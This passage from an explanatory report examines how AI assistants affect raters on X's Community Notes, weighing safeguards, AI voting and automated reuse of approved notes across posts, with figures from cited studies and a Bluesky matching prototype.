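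Overall accuracy hardly changed. The groups were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But on questions that a standard version of the AI got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the three answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. With either kind of help, the groups missed about two fifths of the AI errors they would otherwise have corrected. The overall figures barely show this loss because the groups' accuracy rose on questions the AI got right.

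Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the change, but the raters' choices also suggest that it did. On the test of spotting deception, the AI's top answer was sometimes wrong when one of its other two was right. In those cases, only 11% of the people who picked one of the three answers chose the right one, although they couldn't see which was the AI's top answer.

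The bridging algorithm doesn't protect against shared errors, because an assistant that both camps use can by itself make them agree. Suppose 30% of raters in each camp would mark a false note helpful and the rest would mark it not helpful. With a baseline of 0.2 for each rater, the mean residual is 0.1, so the note can never reach Helpful status. If the assistant endorses the note and raters follow it 60% of the time, 72% will mark it helpful. The mean residual rises to 0.52, and by Laprevotte's formula the note needs only 30 ratings to become Helpful.

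This matters on X because people there already rely heavily on Grok. It drafts many of the notes, and Indicator reports that users tagged it in 447,083 posts between March and September 2025 to ask for a fact-check of another post. Even if X never builds an official assistant, a rater who asks Grok about a note that Grok wrote gets a second opinion from much the same source. During the Los Angeles rumour, some people cited Grok's agreement in notes that defended the false claim.

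### Testing three safeguards

Three design rules could limit the damage: ask for a vote before showing any help, show evidence before verdicts, and use several different assistants. The eleven raters give a rough idea of what the first and last of these could achieve:

| Arrangement | Each rater is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 70% | 92.2% |
| One assistant, followed 60% of the time | 76% | 81.1% |
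| One assistant, followed 30% of the time | 73% | 88.3% |
| Three assistants with unrelated errors, followed 60% of the time | 76% | 91.5% |
| Three assistants with strongly related errors, followed 60% of the time | 76% | 85.3% |

Voting first makes people form their own opinion, which can reduce over-reliance, according to earlier studies that Jain and colleagues cite. If voting first halved how often raters followed the assistant, the majority in the example would recover most of its lost accuracy. But it offers little protection if people can then change their votes. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, everyone judged first, and a single adviser arguing for the wrong answer still changed about half of the correct judgements.

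It would be safer to let the first vote decide a note's status and record the second separately. If many raters changed their minds after seeing the source, X could hold the note back and ask more people. A second vote would take more of each rater's time, so X might ask for one only on notes close to being published.

The DeepMind study is the main support for showing raters evidence before verdicts. Quotations don't remove shared errors, because the same passage can mislead everyone. The assistant also needs web access. In Shi and colleagues' study, accuracy on one set of factual questions fell by 26.3 points when raters saw three answers from an AI without web access.

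Using several assistants works only if they make different mistakes. In the example, eleven raters split between three assistants with unrelated errors do almost as well as raters with no assistant. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. In the last row of the table, all three assistants are assumed to be right or wrong together 60% of the time, which gives the same correlation as between Sonnet and Gemini. The majority then gains only about four points over a single assistant.

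Three versions of Grok would probably do even worse. X would need models from different companies and should assign them to raters at random. If raters could choose, each political camp might pick the assistant that shares its views, which would push ratings further apart and leave more of the accurate notes without a verdict.

None of these safeguards makes the majority in the example more accurate than it was without help, but an assistant that was right 95% of the time would. X could test whether help makes the majority more accurate by giving it to a random half of the raters on a sample of notes and having experts check those notes. It should compare the two groups' verdicts as well as the accuracy of individual raters.

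### Should models vote?

If raters mostly copy the assistant's verdict, X could save their time by letting the assistant vote. The best argument for this is that a model could supply a note's missing ratings in seconds.

AI raters may also be more accurate on questions of fact. DeepMind's fact-checker beat the human majority by seven points across the full set of sentences. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges watch the COVID-19 debates and gave some judges personas with the background and beliefs of particular kinds of people. The judges with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human participants and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. In principle, X could use such personas to represent its various camps.

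Yet raters on X judge whether a note is helpful, which depends partly on taste and expectations. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's judgments of helpfulness with people's by having GPT-5.2 and two human evaluators score 300 AI-written notes. The Spearman rank correlation between the model's and the humans' scores was 0.449, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

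This moderate match would be a weak basis for replacing the vote. GPT-5.2 scored GitSearch's notes only slightly higher than those from a simple version of Supernotes that merges existing notes, with averages of 3.22 and 3.13 out of 5 on posts where both could produce a note. But the human evaluators preferred GitSearch's note in 81% of comparisons.

The figure has limits as a measure of AI raters on X. The two evaluators were researchers familiar with US politics, not Community Notes contributors, and only one of them scored each note. People also disagree about notes, so even a second person might not match the first closely. GPT-5.2 scored each note against a human-written Helpful note without searching the web, which may have led it to undervalue notes that took a different approach. A model trained on X's ratings would probably agree with raters more often.

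Closer agreement wouldn't settle the matter, however, because AI raters that match people's votes exactly add speed but repeat people's mistakes. When the votes differ, X has to decide when to trust the AI over the crowd. The AI may well be right about whether a source supports a claim, but when the question is whether people find a note useful, the system is trying to measure their opinions.

AI votes would also raise a problem of legitimacy, because someone at X would choose the models, write the personas and set the weights. Legitimacy is Li and colleagues' reason for keeping the vote human. R Street suggests giving AI votes less weight than human ones, but this offers little protection when human votes are scarce. If each AI vote counts for a quarter of a human vote, 20 AI votes equal the five human ratings an obscure note might get.

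AI votes would also make the system circular. X already uses models trained on past ratings to write notes and filter drafts. If models supplied the new ratings as well, later models would learn from ratings by earlier ones, and X would have less information about what people think. Schroeder and colleagues found a mild version of this problem. Language models scored significantly higher when the researchers tested them against labels from people who had seen AI suggestions. AI-assisted ratings on X could likewise make AI writers look better without any change in their notes.

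One compromise is to let AI decide the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. This raised accuracy by 1.6 points in the DeepMind experiment, but the gain is smaller in broader tests. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an improvement of 0.4 points over AI alone, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement, at 12.7%. But when they tried to choose which answers to take from people, even the best method for each combination they tested did 0.3 points worse, on average, than using the better source alone.

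AI ratings can still be useful if they don't count towards publication. For example, a model could check the sources of notes that are about to appear and send any that seem poorly supported to more raters. A mistake by the model would then waste some time, but people would still decide whether to publish the note.

### When people won't agree on the facts

Leaving the rating to humans also leaves its faults in place. The Los Angeles rumour is a clear example because the facts were hardly in doubt. Once the data feed had caught up, it showed 21,870 new votes for Pratt, more than for either main rival. The county published the results, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, part of the Trump administration's Justice Department, confirmed that every candidate had received votes in each update.

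DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that repeated the rumour and had about 25 million views in total. Of those notes, 51 corrected the claim, and many linked to the official results or other election data. None of the 60 reached Helpful status. NoteTracker, a research tool that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from notes whose raters disagree, classed nearly all of them as lacking consensus.

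The bridging algorithm worked as intended here, but DiResta argues that it gives a committed political group a veto over basic facts. In her view, Community Notes does well on scams, miracle cures and AI-generated images because no party has a stake in defending them. *The Trust-Consensus Paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) similarly concludes from a year of X's data that the features that make the system credible also limit what it can do about polarising subjects. Organised groups can exploit the same weakness. Simulations cited by Laprevotte suggest that 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they target.

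Better source checks would probably not have saved the Los Angeles notes, because raters could already reach the evidence in one click. Debate might have changed some minds, as it did among the COVID-19 sceptics, but they were paid participants who spent 11 minutes on each claim.

AI raters would also have had problems. In the first hours, Grok called the result anomalous, though it said the data might be incomplete. It firmly rejected the rumour only after corrections had appeared online. By then, AI votes might have been enough to publish a note, but only by overruling the people who objected to it. Posts with millions of views would then have carried an accurate correction, but the objectors might have concluded that the crowd no longer decides which notes appear.

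Raters can agree on political posts, though. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US election after Meta replaced its professional fact-checkers in the country with Community Notes. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, found that notes appeared on politicians' posts, although some weren't fact-checks. People from opposing camps may more readily approve a note that adds background than one that corrects their own side.

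## Reusing an approved note on other posts

When people from opposing camps approve a note, note matching lets that one set of ratings serve many posts that make the same claim. Laprevotte's precedent rule also draws on earlier notes, but it compares their ratings, not their content. The need to reuse ratings is growing. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that the number of notes submitted on X rose by 59% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number of ratings hardly changed.

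Matching also saves time, because a post that repeats an old claim could carry the existing note as soon as it is published. Arora and colleagues cite a study by Chuai and others in which the median note took 18.1 hours to appear, although posts typically get half of their reposts within 6.25 hours.

Without matching, corrections reach few of the posts that need them. ProPublica reviewed 2,000 posts that spread 200 debunked claims about the Israel-Hamas war. About 80% of the posts had no note, and some debunked images and videos had a note on one post but not on others.

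### Four kinds of match

Matching gets harder as the posts have less in common:

| What the posts share | What software has to recognise | How the match can fail |
|---|---|---|
| An image or video | The same picture, perhaps cropped or compressed | One post describes the picture falsely and another describes it correctly |
| A link | The same page, perhaps under another address | The page has changed, or the post links to it in order to criticise it |
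| A claim in different words | The same meaning | The posts are about different people, places or dates |
| Part of a claim | Which part of the note still applies | The edited note makes a statement that raters never approved |

*CommunityFact* (2026), a dataset for testing misinformation detectors, includes examples of the third kind. One claim is that JPMorgan Chase reported $4.875 billion in unrealised silver losses in a regulatory filing on 27 December 2025. A note that the bank made no such filing that day answers the claim without mentioning silver. But a note that France passed several budget measures in 2025 doesn't answer a claim that a new French law raised taxes on small businesses.

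Arora and colleagues used GPT-5.6 to sort 961 English-language notes with Helpful status. It classed 398 as tied to a particular image or video and 97 as tied to the account that posted, such as warnings about impersonators. The other 466, nearly half, corrected claims that anyone could repeat in plain text.

### What X, Meta and fact-checkers do

X reuses notes on images and videos, a feature covered in its contributor guide under "Notes on Media & Links". The note's author marks it as being about the image or video itself. When X extended the feature to video, Social Media Today quoted X's promise that these notes "will automatically show on other posts containing matching videos".

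AI writers can now write media notes too, and X says that these sometimes reach thousands of posts. X's developer reference page *Create Community Notes* includes the setting that marks a note as a media note. A June 2026 draft update to X's developer documentation gives the conditions. The AI writer needs the same surplus of Helpful notes that X requires for the XXL feed. Its media note appears on matching posts only after raters agree that the note isn't specific to one post and would help wherever the image or video appears. Once the note is on a matching post, the AI writer can't submit another note there, so a bad match could also keep out a better note.

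Meta asks its contributors a similar question. If its systems detect identical or nearly identical posts within the same app, people who rate a note also say whether it belongs on those posts. Meta adds the note to them only if enough raters agree, according to *Community Notes*, its guide to the feature. A post's author who finds the note irrelevant can request a review by different contributors, but the note stays up in the meantime.

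On both platforms, people vote once on how widely a note applies, and software finds the matching posts. Neither company describes attaching notes to reworded claims.

Professional fact-checkers, whom Meta still works with outside the United States, also see the same claims repeatedly. *Autonomation, not Automation* (Hrckova, Moro and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with nine fact-checkers in Central Europe and a survey of 24 across 20 European countries. It lists the search for earlier fact-checks among the recognised uses of AI in this work, but reports scepticism about automating the whole process, because steps such as judging a source's credibility need a person. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the current models existed. A tool that suggests an earlier fact-check and leaves the decision to a person would help with the search while respecting that scepticism.

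### How software matches a claim

Researchers have worked for years on matching posts to professional fact-checks, including across languages. Community Notes are harder to match because a fact-checking article usually restates the claim in full, while a note is brief and may make sense only beside the original post.

Arora and colleagues tested whether notes from X could serve posts on Bluesky, a smaller social network. Their system has five steps:

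1. It collects notes with Helpful status, along with the posts they corrected, and leaves out notes that depend on an account, an image or a video.
2. It discards Bluesky posts of one or two words, then posts that share too few distinctive words with any of the corrected claims. It converts the remaining posts into embeddings and keeps only posts whose embeddings are close to a note's. About 10,700 of every million posts survive.
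3. For each surviving post, it retrieves the three closest notes.
4. GPT-5.6 Sol reads the new post, the note and the original post. It decides whether the note would help prevent a reasonable reader from being misled, but does not check again whether the note is true.
5. If the answer is yes, a prototype called Crossnote labels the Bluesky post and adds the note as a reply.

Arora and colleagues set the embedding filter's threshold to keep 99% of known matches, because keeping all of them would have more than doubled the number of posts let through.

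At step 4, the choice of model has much the same effect as a threshold. Arora and colleagues tried three models on 150 pairs in which the note applied and 150 in which it didn't:

| Model | Wrong matches accepted, out of 150 | Right matches rejected, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 43 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 17 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 53 |

They chose Sol because a wrong note on a post does more harm than a missing one. The whole system would cost about $151 per million posts, nearly all of it for Sol. At the rate they collected English-language posts from Bluesky, that comes to about $140 a day. A larger library of notes would let more posts through the filters and raise the cost.

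### How often it works

Two of the researchers labelled 11,900 pairs of claims and Bluesky posts by hand to find out how often claims recur. The claims came from one week of X posts in May 2026, and the Bluesky posts came from that week and the next. Of the 340 claims, 140 appeared on Bluesky at least once. The median recurring claim had three matching posts, and the most common had 31. The researchers looked at no more than 40 candidate posts per claim, so some claims probably had more matches than they found.

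In 47.8% of the 916 matches, the note had already reached Helpful status on X when the Bluesky post appeared. For the rest, the median wait for the note would have been about half a day. Crossnote can't yet go back to label these older posts, and it doesn't run continuously.

Finding a suitable note was easier than confirming that it fit the post. Even after Arora and colleagues added 5,000 unrelated notes to the library, two embedding models not used to build the test each ranked a suitable note in the top three for 99.6% of posts. The full system recovered a match for 635 of the 906 posts known to have one, or 70.1%. Of the rest, the filters lost nine and Sol wrongly rejected 262. The true recovery rate is probably lower, because the researchers had found the known matches with similar search methods.

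The system's precision, the share of its matches that are right, fell from 96.0% on the 300 test pairs to 72.6% on a sample from 1.8 million new Bluesky posts. At that rate, more than a quarter of the notes would have been on the wrong post. The drop could have happened even if Sol judged pairs just as well as before, because half of the test pairs were real matches, while most candidates in a live stream are not. If only one candidate in ten were a real match, Sol's error rates from the test would produce a precision of about 73%.

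### One post in a thousand

The rarer the claim, the more this effect matters. Suppose that 1,000 posts in a million repeat a claim that has an approved note. A matcher finds 95% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest:

right matches = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

wrong matches = 0.001 × 999,000 = 999

The matcher classifies 99.9% of posts correctly, yet more than half of the notes it attaches are on the wrong post. For 99% of its notes to be on the right post, it could wrongly flag only about one post in 100,000.

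A platform can raise the threshold, have people check the matches, or do both. In the table below, the stricter threshold finds only 70% of the real matches but wrongly flags 0.01% of the other posts. The human check approves 95% of right matches and stops 90% of wrong ones. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show the trade-off:

| Arrangement | Matches to check | Right notes attached | Wrong notes attached | Share that are right |
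|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | None | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| Stricter threshold | None | 700 | 100 | 87.5% |
| Original threshold and human check | 1,949 | 903 | 100 | 90.0% |
| Stricter threshold and human check | 800 | 665 | 10 | 98.5% |

The stricter threshold loses 250 right notes but avoids about 900 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong note does at least a third as much harm as a right note does good. The human check keeps most of the right notes but takes people's time. If ten people voted on each of the 1,949 matches, the platform would need about 22 votes for each right note. That is far fewer than the 304 ratings R Street counted for each Helpful AI note, although those raters also had to judge whether the note itself was sound.

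A single checker might not stop 90% of the wrong matches. When two of the researchers separately judged 186 of the system's live matches, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. Both approved 63%, and at least one approved 89%. They reached the figure of 72.6% only after discussing their disagreements. More than a quarter of those disagreements came from reading errors.

Half of the disagreements involved just two notes. A platform could therefore avoid many doubtful matches by not reusing a few ambiguous notes, without holding a vote on every post.

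### When approval does not carry over

Raters approve a note for a particular post, and the same note can be useless or wrong on another. The new post may be a joke about the claim, or it may quote the claim to correct it, in which case a note would make an accurate post look misleading. Arora and colleagues tell their model to reject a match if the post already contains the correction. The problem remains even when two posts contain identical media, because people also share a fake video to warn others that it is fake.

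The model can also read too much into a vague post. In one of Arora and colleagues' examples, a Bluesky user wrote that "that guy" was only sorry because he got caught. The system attached a note about a celebrity's apology, although nothing in the post identified the celebrity. The model had taken the name from the note. Arora and colleagues suggest first deciding whether both posts are about the same person and event, using the surrounding conversation if necessary, and only then asking whether the note applies.

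Differences in timing cause similar mistakes. Suppose a post says that a country is reaching 55°C today, and a note on it says that measurements are closer to 47°C. If someone later writes that forecasters expect 55°C tomorrow, the note doesn't address that forecast.

Notes can also go out of date when a court rules or a government changes its policy. This is a particular risk on X because later ratings can't remove a note once its status has locked. A reused note could therefore spread old information long after the original post has disappeared from people's feeds. Arora and colleagues propose estimating how long each note will stay valid and rechecking its sources before reuse.

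A note approved on X may also be less helpful on another platform. It passes the vote on X because X's contributors agree on it, and Bluesky's users may be divided in different ways. Arora and colleagues tested whether notes fitted the posts, but not whether Bluesky users found them helpful.

### Comparing the safeguards

The simplest protection is to restrict automatic reuse to identical media. Software can recognise a copied video much more reliably than a reworded claim, and X and Meta already come close to doing this. However, text claims, which account for nearly half of the notes in Arora and colleagues' sample, still need a new note each time. A note can also still be attached to the post of someone who shares a fake video as a warning.

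Li and colleagues suggest handling that case by letting users vote down the match without voting down the note. This keeps the original approval intact and shows the platform which of its decisions was wrong. X's media notes have a similar feature. X links each rating to the post where the rater saw the note, so it can identify posts that the note doesn't fit.

People can vote on a match before or after the note appears on the new post. If they vote after, readers see a wrong match until enough people object, and a post with a small audience may never get enough votes. Voting first delays the note, but people can judge a match faster than a new note because they don't need to check the sources again. For reworded claims, where more than a quarter of the matches were wrong in the live test, the vote should come first. A platform could start with the posts that are spreading fastest, where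 a note would reach the most people.

Li and colleagues also consider labelling a reused note as "adapted from a previously rated note". A label requires no extra work from raters and prevents readers from assuming that people approved the note for the post they are reading. A link to the original post would help readers more, since they could see what the note was written to address. But a label doesn't remove a wrong note, so it can only supplement the other safeguards.

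Adapted notes need the strongest safeguards. An adapted note is an approved note edited for use on a new post, unlike a Supernote, which merges several notes on one post. Arora and colleagues would allow a model to extract the relevant sentence or make small changes, such as adding a name or date. The result would have to follow from the original note, keep its sources and be clearly marked as an adaptation. Li and colleagues leave open whether a model could make minor edits alone or should only propose them. Neither team tested any edits.

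Until someone does, it is safer to have humans approve every edit. Even a small edit can change a claim, as when Claude Haiku reversed a student's argument while correcting the grammar. A platform could show raters the old and new wording side by side and ask only about the difference, which would take less time than rating a new note. If an edit adds a fact that the original sources don't support, the platform should treat the text as a new note and put it through the full vote.
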